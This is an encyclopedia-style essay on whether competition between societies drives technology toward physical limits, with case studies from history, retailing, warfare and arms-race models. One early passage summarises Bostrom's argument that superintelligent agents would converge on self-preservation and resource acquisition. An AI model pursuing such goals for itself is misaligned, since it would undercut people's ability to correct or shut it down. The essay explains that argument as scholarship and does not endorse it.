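# Competitive selection and the drive toward maximum technology

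## What does it mean for competition, not shared values, to drive technology?

Competitive selection for technology is a proposed explanation of why human societies have become more technologically capable over the long run, and why they might continue to do so until they reach the limits of physics. Its proponents argue that societies that neglect technology lose to rivals, who conquer them, outgrow them or leave them little choice but to copy. On this view, the societies that remain after many rounds of competition are technologically capable, whether or not their people cared much about technology. Writers have applied the idea to the spread of farming and to early states, and a few have applied it to the future settlement of other stars.

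Capability here means what a society can do with its technology and organization, including fighting, producing and expanding. The definition includes organization because machines are hard to separate from ways of running things. The philosopher Bostrom (2007), in *The Future of Humanity*, defines technology as all the useful information that people can pass on through culture, including language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors and machine guns. By that definition, an army's drill is as much a part of its capability as its rifles.

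A simpler explanation than competition is that technology advances because people want what it gives them. Capability would rise under either explanation, so they are easy to confuse.

### Technology as a means to almost anything

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the simpler explanation in a general form. The paper is about artificial agents far more intelligent than people, though Bostrom also applies the reasoning to people. The argument depends on the difference between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Final goals could vary enormously. One agent might want to count the grains of sand on a beach, and another to calculate digits of pi forever. But some instrumental goals would help with nearly any final goal, so agents with very different final goals would tend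 to share them. Bostrom calls these instrumental goals convergent. One is staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists can do little to achieve its final goals. Another is acquiring resources.

Technological perfection is Bostrom's name for the convergent goal of ever more efficient technology. Better technology, at its simplest, is a more efficient way of turning inputs into outputs that the agent values. With better algorithms, a software agent thinks faster on the same hardware. With better engineering, an agent that has to build things can make a wider range of them more quickly, from cheaper materials and with less energy. An agent therefore has a reason to seek better technology whatever its goals, because it can get more of what it values from the resources it has.

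This reasoning does not involve rivals. Bostrom's main example is a superintelligent singleton. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level and no serious rival. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, so the word covers more than world government. A government that ruled the whole Earth would not qualify, however, if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world to its liking, probably including self-replicating spacecraft, although it might also have reasons to forgo particular technologies.

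Bostrom adds two qualifications to the idea that technological perfection is a convergent goal. First, an agent must obtain a technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has, and sometimes the gain is not worth the trouble. Second, and more important here, a technology is better or worse only relative to somebody's ends. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who foresaw that the looms would make their skills worthless may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. Bostrom concludes that technological perfection can count as a convergent goal only if one judges a technology's benefits and drawbacks in its actual social setting and by the final values of a specified agent.

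This qualification protects the argument from an obvious objection, but it also limits what the argument can explain. The mill owner had a reason to install the looms and the weaver had a reason to resist them, each for his own ends. Convergence alone does not settle which of them would prevail. To explain that, we have to look at what happened to the people who used the machines and those who did without.

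### Technology that no one need want

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some variants survive, grow or are copied more than others. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's version to three conditions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents pass their advantage on to their offspring. Darwin used wolves as an illustration. Longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and leave more long-legged young, so legs get longer over the generations without any wolf wanting them to.

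Societies do not have young in that sense, but they do hand things down. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats social transmission, through imitation, teaching and language, as a process of inheritance that runs alongside the genetic one. A practice can therefore spread because neighbours take it up, with nobody dying. Applied to whole societies, the selection argument runs as follows:

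1. There are several independent actors, such as tribes, states or firms, and none of them can command the rest.
2. They differ in how much they put into capability, and the differences last.
3. The more capable actors survive more often, grow faster or attract more imitators.
4. No one can stop the process.
5. So capability rises across the population, whatever its members value.

The second clause of step 2 is easy to overlook. Suppose an empire expands through superior arms, but its provinces never learn to make them and the skill dies with the founding generation. The empire has succeeded without any lasting gain in capability. The same problem arises in biology. The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out that a trait may fail to spread even if successful parents have it and offspring generally resemble their parents, because the parents with the most offspring may be the ones whose offspring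 resemble them least.

Step 3 contains three routes, which leave different amounts of room for choice. If farmers outnumber foragers and push them off the land, the foragers' opinion of farming does not affect the result. Copying, however, requires somebody to decide to copy. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that governments take up new technology so that foreign powers cannot easily attack or coerce them. A government that buys artillery for this reason wants it as a means of staying independent. "No one need want it" is therefore too strong if it means that nobody ever chooses a technology. The selection argument requires only the weaker claim that nobody has to value capability for itself or favour the general direction in which all these choices push the world.

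The two explanations overlap, but they have different implications if rivals disappear. A government that bought artillery out of fear would have no reason to buy more, while an agent calculating pi would still want a faster computer. Bostrom likewise notes that reasons for developing technology that arise from unwanted arms races would not apply to a singleton. The explanations also differ when rivals remain but a ruler sees no use for better technology. If shared values alone drove technology, that society would stay as it is, with little further effect. If the selection argument is right, the society shrinks, falls or gets a new policy, and the average level of technology across societies rises.

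The argument depends heavily on step 4. A singleton could halt the process, and so could anything else able to enforce restraint. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names three conditions that might do this: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage so large that an actor can safely ignore its competitors. Without any of them, Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

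Assadi's test is whether the world ends up persistently and significantly different from what the dominant actors would have chosen at the outset, had they been able to choose. A compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied does not count, because the parties could have agreed to it beforehand. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose does not count either, as when a society holds elections or lets firms bid for customers. The definition leaves open whether the result is bad.

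### An everyday case: shops on Sundays

This happened on a small scale in British retailing in 1994, when Parliament legalised Sunday trading for large shops. Supermarkets and do-it-yourself chains had already been opening on Sundays for at least three years. Connon (1994) reported in *Sunday trading, brought within the law at last, is old hat* that two of the most vehement opponents, Marks & Spencer and John Lewis, which owned the Waitrose supermarkets, were giving in. Waitrose had long complained of losing business to competitors who broke the law. It now planned to open about 18 of its 108 shops on Sundays, in places where it said customers would benefit. Industry observers thought these were the places where competition had hurt it most. Marks & Spencer, which Connon called a reluctant convert, chose tourist towns, shopping centres and other areas where it expected to lose trade by staying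 shut.

Sunday trading shows each step of the argument. The shops were independent and kept different hours, and trade moved to the ones that opened on Sundays. A law that many shops ignored could not stop the change, and Sunday opening spread even to companies that had campaigned against it.

But John Lewis kept its department stores closed, even in the weeks before Christmas, and Connon attributed this to the company's commitment to its full-time staff. The Independent also reported that Harrods and Selfridges were staying shut, but that Waitrose, widely seen as one of the weaker supermarkets, could not stay out of Sunday trading. John Lewis owned Waitrose, so the same owner, with the same view of Sundays, behaved differently in its two businesses, and the difference seems to reflect how hard rivals were pressing each one. Supermarkets and department stores differ in other ways too, so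 the comparison is not a clean experiment. Still, it suggests that competitive pressure comes in degrees, and that an actor with some slack can keep acting on a preference that puts it at a disadvantage, at least for a time.

The more profitable practice does not always win, either. *Why Shops Close Again* (Kosfeld, 1999) uses evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that tracks which strategies spread through a population, to model a retail economy soon after a government has deregulated shopping hours. Shop owners and customers face a coordination problem. Staying open at night is profitable only if customers come, and customers come only if they expect to find shops open. The two groups can therefore fail to settle on late opening even where it would benefit both. Step 3 is thus an empirical premise, and it can be false in a particular case even when everyone can see which practice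 would benefit them.

### Three claims that often run together

The conclusion of the selection argument is only that competition raises capability. People who accept the argument sometimes take it to establish also that competition raises capability to the maximum, or that the result is good, but each of these is a separate claim.

Technological maturity is a state in which a civilization's capabilities are close to the maximum that physics allows. The five steps do not show that competition leads to this state, because they compare actors only with one another. An army needs to be better than the army across the border, but an army that good may still be far from the best possible. Also, in many biological cases, selection keeps a population from changing. If each of two variants spreads when it is the rarer one, the population settles into a stable mixture and selection keeps it there.

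Bostrom describes a separate route to something like maturity. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Competition is only one of the things that might keep development going. A singleton, for example, might approach maturity for its own purposes, with no competitors. Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false, for instance if some possible technology is too difficult for even an indefinitely long effort to produce. Competition may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching maximum technology.

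Whether the result is good is a further question. Bostrom avoids calling the growth of technological capability "progress" because it is "far from a conceptual truth" that such growth makes things go better, even if it mostly has so far. Assadi makes a similar point about selection, arguing that fitness and moral desirability are different properties. They may well be correlated, since the present world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolutionary processes, but showing that the correlation is perfect would take a further argument.

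A dispute over car dealers in Illinois shows that people can agree about what competition will do and disagree about whether it is good. State law forbade dealers to sell cars on Sundays, and in 2013 a state senator proposed to repeal the ban. Some dealers objected that without it, a few of them would open on Sundays and most of the others would probably have to follow. In *Request for Comment on Senate Bill 2629* (2014), staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, accepted this prediction but argued that it showed why more competition is good for consumers, who would find it easier to compare prices. The dealers could not lawfully agree among themselves to close on Sundays. The FTC had taken action in the 1980s against Detroit dealers who agreed to limit their hours, and a federal appeals court upheld its finding that the agreement was anticompetitive.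 Only the legislature could stop the process, and whether it should depended on whose interests one put first.

The separation matters in debates on existential risk, which is the risk of an outcome that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Some writers in these debates measure humanity's potential by technological maturity. If competition can bring a civilization to maturity while removing much of what people value, that civilization would score well on this measure but could still have lost most of what made its future worth protecting.

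## How can selection raise capability when no one aims at it?

Besides conquest and faster growth, capability can spread through two kinds of copying. Groups may copy a rival because it is visibly doing well, or they may adopt its methods out of fear before it has harmed them. Of these four channels, only conquest has to end other groups, and even then most of their members may survive.

### Conquest and growth

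The Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, show how conquest can favour a practice with no obvious connection to war. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) draw on the anthropologist Raymond Kelly's study of the two peoples' bridewealth, the payment that a groom's family makes to the bride's. Nuer customs held larger tribes together than Dinka customs did, and larger tribes could field larger forces. The Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many Dinka lineages survived the fighting, and the Nuer often absorbed them.

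Richerson and colleagues argue that two human habits keep this absorption from undoing the selection. People tend to copy the majority around them, and groups punish those who break their rules, so refugees end up living much as their hosts do instead of making the winning group more like the one it beat. Newcomers keep their genes, so this kind of conquest selects among cultures far more strongly than among genes.

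Growth can produce the same result without a battle. *Shared intentions and the advance of cumulative culture in hunter-gatherers* (2015) models a population of small groups, each with its own level of technology. Members of a group choose between the current technology and the next one up. Two people who both use the new one do better than two who both use the old one, but a mismatched pair gets nothing. A better technology can therefore fail to spread because too few others use it, much as late opening can in Kosfeld's model of shops. Once nine in ten members have switched, the group moves up a level. At the end of each generation, every group has a fixed chance of facing another group picked at random. If the other group has a higher level of technology, a copy of it replaces the first group.

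Replacement in this model can only raise the average level of technology, although nobody in it cares about the average. In the paper, replacement can represent either violent conflict or groups with different technology expanding and dying out at different rates. Outside the model, the slower-growing group need not die out. It may keep all its land and people while its share of the total falls.

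### Copying and fear

Whether a practice can spread without any group failing depends partly on whether outsiders can see it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with a gang of lobster fishers that might adopt radios or an effective bookkeeping system. Neighbouring gangs can see the radio antennas on its boats and copy them. They can't see its bookkeeping system, which might spread only because gangs without one tend to fail while gangs with one expand or multiply.

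The same difference applies to states. A government can buy a rival's rifles, but a working tax administration is harder to observe in full, and a government can't test one on a small scale before committing to it. Imitation should therefore spread weapons and machines more easily than the organization behind them.

A practice can spread quickly when people can copy it from other groups. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson adapt a standard model of imitation to a population divided into groups, and find that norms that benefit the group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions. Imitation also lets people combine good norms that arose in different places. Conquest does this less well, because conquerors tend to spread their whole way of life, including the parts that didn't help them win.

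A believable threat is enough to make states adopt technology out of fear, even if no state has lost to a rival. One state's precautions can then alarm its neighbours and prompt them to adopt more technology too (the security dilemma). States usually have something to adopt. Milner and Solstad point out that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad, and that differences in how intensively they use it account for much of the difference in their economic development. Adoption therefore matters much more than invention for most countries.

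### The parable of the tribes

*The Parable of the Tribes* (Schmookler, 1984) bases a theory of civilization on what happens when one group turns aggressive. Several tribes live within reach of one another, and all can have peace if all choose it. Suppose one tribe wants to expand. It kills the people of a neighbouring tribe and takes their land. It defeats a second tribe and keeps the people as subjects, reorganized to serve it. A third tribe flees to a remote and undesirable place, and the aggressor takes its land. The rest resist by adopting the weapons and organization that made the aggressor dangerous.

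The threatened tribes face destruction, absorption, withdrawal or imitation. Schmookler argues that all four spread what he calls the ways of power. Even withdrawal does so, because the aggressor gains territory, although the tribe that flees keeps its way of life. Schmookler also thinks flight only delays the threat, because transport improves, new methods make poor land worth taking, and growing populations want room. Flight is also hard for any society with dense settlements and fields. The process continues because peace requires everyone's consent, whereas "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power".

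Schmookler argues that selection for power could set the long-run direction of civilization while most people were busy with other things. He does not think that people mostly want power. He compares societies to the British moths that darkened over generations after coal dust coated the country, because predators spotted the pale ones. Colour did not become central to how the moths flew or what they ate. Selection requires societies to differ, however. Schmookler believes that hunter-gatherer bands lived too similarly for selection among them to matter much, and that farming changed this by making many kinds of society possible.

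The weakest step in Schmookler's argument is the claim that resisting an aggressor requires imitating it. A people protected by mountains or sea may be able to defend itself with far less power than its attacker has. Several peaceful tribes might also band together without coming to resemble the aggressor. Schmookler could rightly answer that a standing alliance is itself a change of organization for the sake of power, but it is a much milder change than becoming a conquering state.

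Schmookler raises the difficult case of the Mongols, nomads who conquered the far more elaborate civilization of China and then adopted Chinese ways. He answers that the Mongols were as advanced as anyone in warfare and that they struck when China was divided. Once in charge, they could exploit China's wealth only through Chinese institutions, because herders had no system of their own that could produce as much.

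This is a plausible reading of the history, but it uses "power" loosely. If the word can mean horsemanship before a conquest and tax collection afterwards, one can call whatever survives powerful, and no evidence could count against the theory. A real test would measure capability first and then see who survived. Large databases of past societies, such as Seshat, make such a test more feasible. Schmookler's own claim is fairly modest. He holds that selection for power has been an extremely important force in history, but not the only one, and he leaves open how far the modern spread of industry was forced and how far people chose it.

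### Dafoe's military–economic adaptationism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a related mechanism, military–economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition hold social and technical change to certain paths. He was responding to historians and sociologists of technology who rejected the idea that technology shapes society by a logic of its own, because when they looked closely they saw only people making decisions. Dafoe thinks they were right about the details but had no good explanation for the long-run trends. He offers competition as the link between people's decisions and those trends.

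In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Dafoe describes several levels of selection. People can decide locally what to build, but if they want it to spread, they need resources and face economic competition. A society that prospers may still lose a war, and one that does well in both trade and war may ruin its environment. A way of living can therefore flourish for generations and then fail at a higher level. Critics of technological determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

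Wars are rare in any one place, so Dafoe's argument requires the competition to work between wars as well. To explain how it can, he borrows the idea of vicarious selection from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel, where they can reject a bad design without the expense of building an aeroplane and watching it crash. In the same way, a ruler can imagine an invasion and reform the army before it comes.

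Dafoe admits that this makes the evidence ambiguous, because once leaders have absorbed the threat, a historian could just as well attribute their reforms to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. He therefore likes the case of Japan, where the pressure came from outside on a known date. The Tokugawa government, which ruled for more than two centuries, brought gun makers together and paid them not to make guns. Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says that Japan lost the technology. Still, the country had fallen far behind by 1853, when Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon and promised to return with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval led to the Meiji Restoration, and Japan's new leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

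Japan's rulers could neglect guns while the sea protected the country, but they adopted them once steamships had ended that protection, even though no one had conquered Japan. This is a clear case of adoption out of fear, but Dafoe picked it for its clarity, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

His British example is weaker. He says local power stations suited the country's taste for local control until they became too expensive, and Britain adopted a national grid around the Second World War. But in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the grid, so the war cannot have prompted the decision, though the saving in cost was real.

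Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but he thinks it still operates. He points out that a warning about losing ground to an adversary can push a government into internal reform.

### How long does selection take?

Growth is the easiest channel to put numbers on. Suppose that a group makes up 1% of a population and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, with no conquest and no copying. The ratio of its members to everyone else starts at 1 to 99. For the group to make up 99% of the population, the ratio has to reach 99 to 1, which is 99 × 99 = 9,801 times larger. If growth compounds continuously, the time this takes is the natural logarithm of 9,801, divided by the difference in growth rates:

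*t* = ln(9,801) / 0.01 ≈ 920 years

| Lead in growth rate | Time from 1% to 50% | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year | about 4,600 years | about 9,200 years |
| 1 point a year | about 460 years | about 920 years |
| 5 points a year | about 92 years | about 184 years |

Only the difference between the growth rates matters, so the result is the same whether the rest of the population is growing or shrinking. A small lead is enough if it lasts, but its effect is barely visible at first. After a century with a one-point lead, the group still has less than 3% of the population.

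But the lead has to last. Farming gave its users an advantage for thousands of years, so it could have spread by growth alone even with a lead of a fraction of a point. A particular design of steam engine was out of date within decades. If everyone else copied the group's technology after fifty years, ending its lead, a one-point lead would have taken the group from 1% to about 1.6% of the population, and a five-point lead would have taken it to about 11%. Nearly everyone who ended up with the technology would have got it by copying.

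When technology changes faster than populations, differences in population growth can do little to select particular machines. They might still select a disposition to invent or adopt new ones, if some societies kept that disposition through many rounds of technology. But the difference between societies would have to last for centuries while their tools, institutions and rulers changed, and their rivals would have strong reasons to copy the disposition.

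### Clans in New Guinea

Conquest can work faster than growth if groups disappear often enough. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson tested this with ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that, among the peoples they examined, 1.6% to 31.3% of groups went extinct in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented cases, the rate was 18%. Typically a clan lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members scattered to relatives in other clans. From such rates, Soltis and colleagues estimated that a practice that benefits the group could spread to most groups in a region in 500 to 1,000 years.

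A rough calculation shows why selection among clans takes centuries. Suppose that 16.7% of the clans without some useful practice break up in each generation, that clans with the practice never do, and that copies of randomly chosen clans replace those that break up. The practice would spread from a tenth of the clans to nine tenths in about 26 generations, or 660 years. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives the extinction rate from the same study as 10% every 25 years, which would lengthen the spread to about 1,100 years. Real selection would take longer than either estimate, because clans with good practices also lose wars.

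These figures show that selection by conquest could work, but not what it favoured. Richerson and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original study, say that the New Guinea cases contained little information about which practices helped clans survive.

Turchin, who studies the rise of large states, objects more basically that the clans are the wrong groups to count. New Guinea has had farming for almost as long as the Fertile Crescent, and by one estimate 35% of Mae Enga men died of causes related to war. If war between groups builds large and capable societies, it should have built them there, but it did not. Turchin argues that this is because clans mostly fought other clans of the same people, so when one destroyed another, a near-copy of the loser took its place. Whole peoples with their own languages rarely disappeared, as the survival of more than 1,000 languages on the island suggests.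 He attributes this to mountains and dense forest, and contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where one people could spread across thousands of kilometres and displace earlier languages.

Counting languages is an imperfect measure, because people can keep their language while borrowing their neighbours' crops and weapons. But Turchin seems right in his main point that a great deal of killing produces very little selection if the groups that replace one another are nearly the same.

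### States that rarely die

Kenneth Waltz applied both selection and imitation to modern states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), a founding work of structural realism. No authority stands above states, so a state that looks after itself badly will fail to prosper or become vulnerable to attack. Other states see this and copy the most successful, so the main powers come to have similar weapons and even similar strategies. Waltz calls this pressure to conform socialization.

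Selection by elimination requires states to die, however, and Waltz himself observed that few do, compared with firms. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal reports that half the countries on a world map in 1816 no longer exist, but that states have rarely disappeared since 1945. She credits a norm against conquest, which the United States has promoted. She also finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, have been the most likely to die. If location largely determines which states die, then elimination was a poor way of selecting for capability even before 1945.

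The natural reply is that capability rises mostly through imitation. Japan's rulers could learn from Perry's ships without their state ceasing to exist, and other governments could learn from what happened to Japan. State deaths might even be rare because governments adapt in time, just as aircraft crash less often when designers can test them in wind tunnels.

I think this reply is largely right, but if few deaths fit the theory as well as many would, we can't use the death rate to judge whether the theory is true. We need other evidence, such as whether countries adopt technology faster when they face more competition. Milner and Solstad argue that the structure of the international system affects how hard states compete, which in turn affects how willing leaders are to enact policies that speed up adoption. If fear drives adoption, it should be faster when competition between states is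 fiercer, but if people simply want what technology gives them, competition should make little difference.

Imitation also makes the outcome less certain, because a state that copies has to work out what made its rival strong, whereas a conquered state loses whether or not its leaders understood why. The leaders of the copying state may pick the wrong thing, and they are more likely to notice a rival's battleships than the bookkeeping that helped the rival fund them.

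## Why do rivals who would all prefer restraint keep arming?

Two rivals can both prefer mutual restraint and still both arm, if each does better by arming whatever the other does. Suppose states A and B each choose whether to arm or hold back. Each cell in this table gives A's result first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
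| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to arm or hold back, and each prefers outcomes with higher scores. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too, but 4 by arming, since an armed state can bully an unarmed one. If B arms, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by arming. A therefore arms in either case. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is the simplest multipolar trap, a situation in which several independent actors each have reason to make a choice that leaves them all worse off when they all make it.

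Officials have reasoned like this about real decisions. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain, but would have avoided the worst case. The memorandum's author therefore favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

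In the table, each state gains by arming alone. A state that only wanted to be left in peace would have little use for that advantage. If it values mutual restraint at 4 and arming alone at 3, holding back is its best reply to a rival that holds back, though arming is still its best reply to a rival that arms. This is a Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. All the hunters would prefer the stag, but they may fail to catch it because they doubt one another.

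How much doubt it takes to make a state arm depends on what the state stands to lose. If the payoffs can be averaged, A should hold back in the Stag Hunt as long as it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. But being caught unarmed might mean conquest. If that outcome is worth −10 instead of 1, A should hold back only if it is more than 92% sure that B will too.

Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited is the main obstacle to cooperation between states. States that can survive a mistake can wait to see what a rival does before responding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions because it was an island with stable politics. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, and its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller neighbours. Rivals also face the same choice year after year, and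 Jervis points out that even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, arming is no longer the only rational policy if the game repeats indefinitely.

### Alexander's general form

Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularized the idea of multipolar traps with a list of ten examples. One is a lake with 1,000 identical fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each makes $700. But a farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution, so farmers have reason to keep switching off filters until profits are back at zero.

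Arms races are another example in Alexander's essay. Alexander reckons that large countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defence. In peacetime this spending only takes money from things like health and education, but a country that spent too little would risk invasion by a neighbour that spent more.

In general, people compete for one thing, and some find they can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. They prosper, while competitors who refuse to make the same sacrifice die out. In the end everyone's relative position is about what it was before, but everyone is worse off.

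This formula combines selection with deliberate choice, but choice can be enough on its own. The fish farmers switch off their filters because each calculates that it will save money, and no farm has to close for this to happen. Alexander also thinks the process continues until nothing is left to sacrifice, but neither example shows this. A government that ruined its economy to buy weapons would soon be able to afford fewer of them.

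Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the gloomy result depends on assuming that people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would be enough to avoid it. On a simple reading, a 95% selfish farmer counts other people's money at 5% of its value, which isn't enough to save the lake. Switching off a filter gains the farmer $299 and costs the other 999 farms $999 in total, which the farmer feels as a loss of only about $50. The farmer would have to count other people's money at about 30% of its value to leave the filter on. More kindness also wouldn't remove the problem in the Stag Hunt, where both sides already want peace and lack only confidence in each other.

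### The security dilemma

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described how such a lack of confidence can reinforce itself. Wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry about attack, so it acquires power to protect itself from the others' power. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst too. Herz saw the atomic stand-off of the time as an extreme case of a dilemma as old as human history.

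Jervis contrasts bars on a house's windows, which alarm only burglars, with a state's defences, which can also threaten states that mean it no harm. Britain needed a navy to keep its sea lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. The Germans knew, though the British often forgot, that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

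How severe the dilemma is depends, in Jervis's account, on two things. One is the offence-defence balance, or how costly it is to attack and take something compared with holding it. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Together they give four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and striking first pays | The dilemma exists, but states can often be secure together |
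| **Weapons can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Restraint is most stable when defence has the advantage and defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. In Jervis's nuclear example, both superpowers rely on submarine-launched missiles. Land-based missiles can destroy the other side's missiles before launch, so when one side builds more, the other becomes less safe. Submarine-launched missiles can hit cities in retaliation but are little use against other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without the other having to respond. This requires governments to care only about being able to retaliate. If they believe that a larger arsenal impresses allies, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war, they may race anyway.

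When defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike, restraint can still last if the states are roughly equal in strength and don't insist on too much safety. Jervis thinks this case comes closest to most periods of history, because fortifications favour the defender but the armies that support them can also attack. When attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapons can be told apart, restraint is likely to last only if the advantage is small. Peaceful states can then buy defensive weapons and rely on having warning if a neighbour buys offensive ones. If the advantage is large, even a peaceful state may strike first.

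Restraint is not stable when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons cannot be told apart from defensive ones. Europe before 1914 resembled this case, but largely because its leaders misjudged the technology. They had seen Bismarck win quick, easy wars and expected the next war to be similar, but trenches and machine guns had given defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if leaders had understood this, both France and Germany could have made themselves secure, and nobody would have had a reason to strike first. Rivals can therefore keep arming because they wrongly believe that attack has the advantage.

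Restraint is also risky if one of the states actually wants conquest. Between the world wars, Britain and France expected defence to keep its advantage over attack, and adopted a relaxed military posture that posed little danger to Germany. Germany, dissatisfied with the status quo, looked for ways to break through strong defences. Realists disagree about whether governments can recognize such a state in time. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, offensive realists hold that states cannot know one another's motives, while defensive realists think that a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture.

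### Richardson's equations

Jervis argues that if defence is cheaper than attack, a state can offset its rival's new weapons by adding a smaller amount of its own. The rival's next response is smaller still, and the arms race dies down. If each response has to be larger than the last, the arms race escalates.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, had already put exchanges like this into equations. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two states, then:

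*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of each equation is how fast a state's arms are growing. For the state with arms *x*, *k* measures how strongly it reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* measures how strongly the cost and fatigue of its own arms hold it back. The last term, *g*, is its grievance, which makes it arm even against an unarmed rival. For the other state, *l*, *b* and *h* correspond to *k*, *a* and *g*.

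Suppose that *a* = 1, *g* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, with the same values on both sides. Arms stop changing when 0.5*x* − *x* + 10 = 0, so each state settles at 20. If neither reacted to the other, *k* would be 0 and each would settle at 10. Reacting has doubled the arms on both sides without giving either an advantage. As reactions get stronger, the cost rises steeply:

| Reaction to rival's arms (*k*) | Level at which each state settles |
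|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1.2 | never settles |

With *k* = 1.2, the equation balances only at −50, and a state can't have a negative quantity of weapons. If time is measured in years and both states start at 20, each has about 140 after five years and 467 after ten.

The condition for stability is *ab* > *kl*, meaning that the product of the two states' restraining terms must exceed the product of their reactions. A state that reacts weakly can therefore stabilize a race with one that reacts strongly. For example, if one state reacts at 1.2 and the other at 0.5, with everything else as before, they settle at 55 and 37.5.

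*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* points out that an arms race can start even when both sides are content, if they react strongly enough to each other's arms. Suppose that each state has a grievance term *g* of −10, so that it would disarm if left alone, but has a reaction coefficient of 1.2. Their arms dwindle if both start below 50, but they race if both start above it, perhaps because of an old war or a false alarm. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness of this kind.

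In Richardson's equations, however, an arms race always settles if each state responds only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, because the urge to arm disappears once the two are level. The race can escalate without limit only if states fear the absolute size of a rival's arsenal, even when their own is just as large.

### Do real states react to one another?

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the points lay close to a straight line. Its slope implied that reactions were stronger than restraint, so the race was unstable.

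The fit was very good, but it rested on four data points. Adding the budgets together also hid whether the alliances were reacting to each other, which was what Richardson most needed to know. The total would have grown in much the same way if arms makers and generals at home had been pushing up each country's budget. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, calls this an identification problem, because quite different models can predict the same figures.

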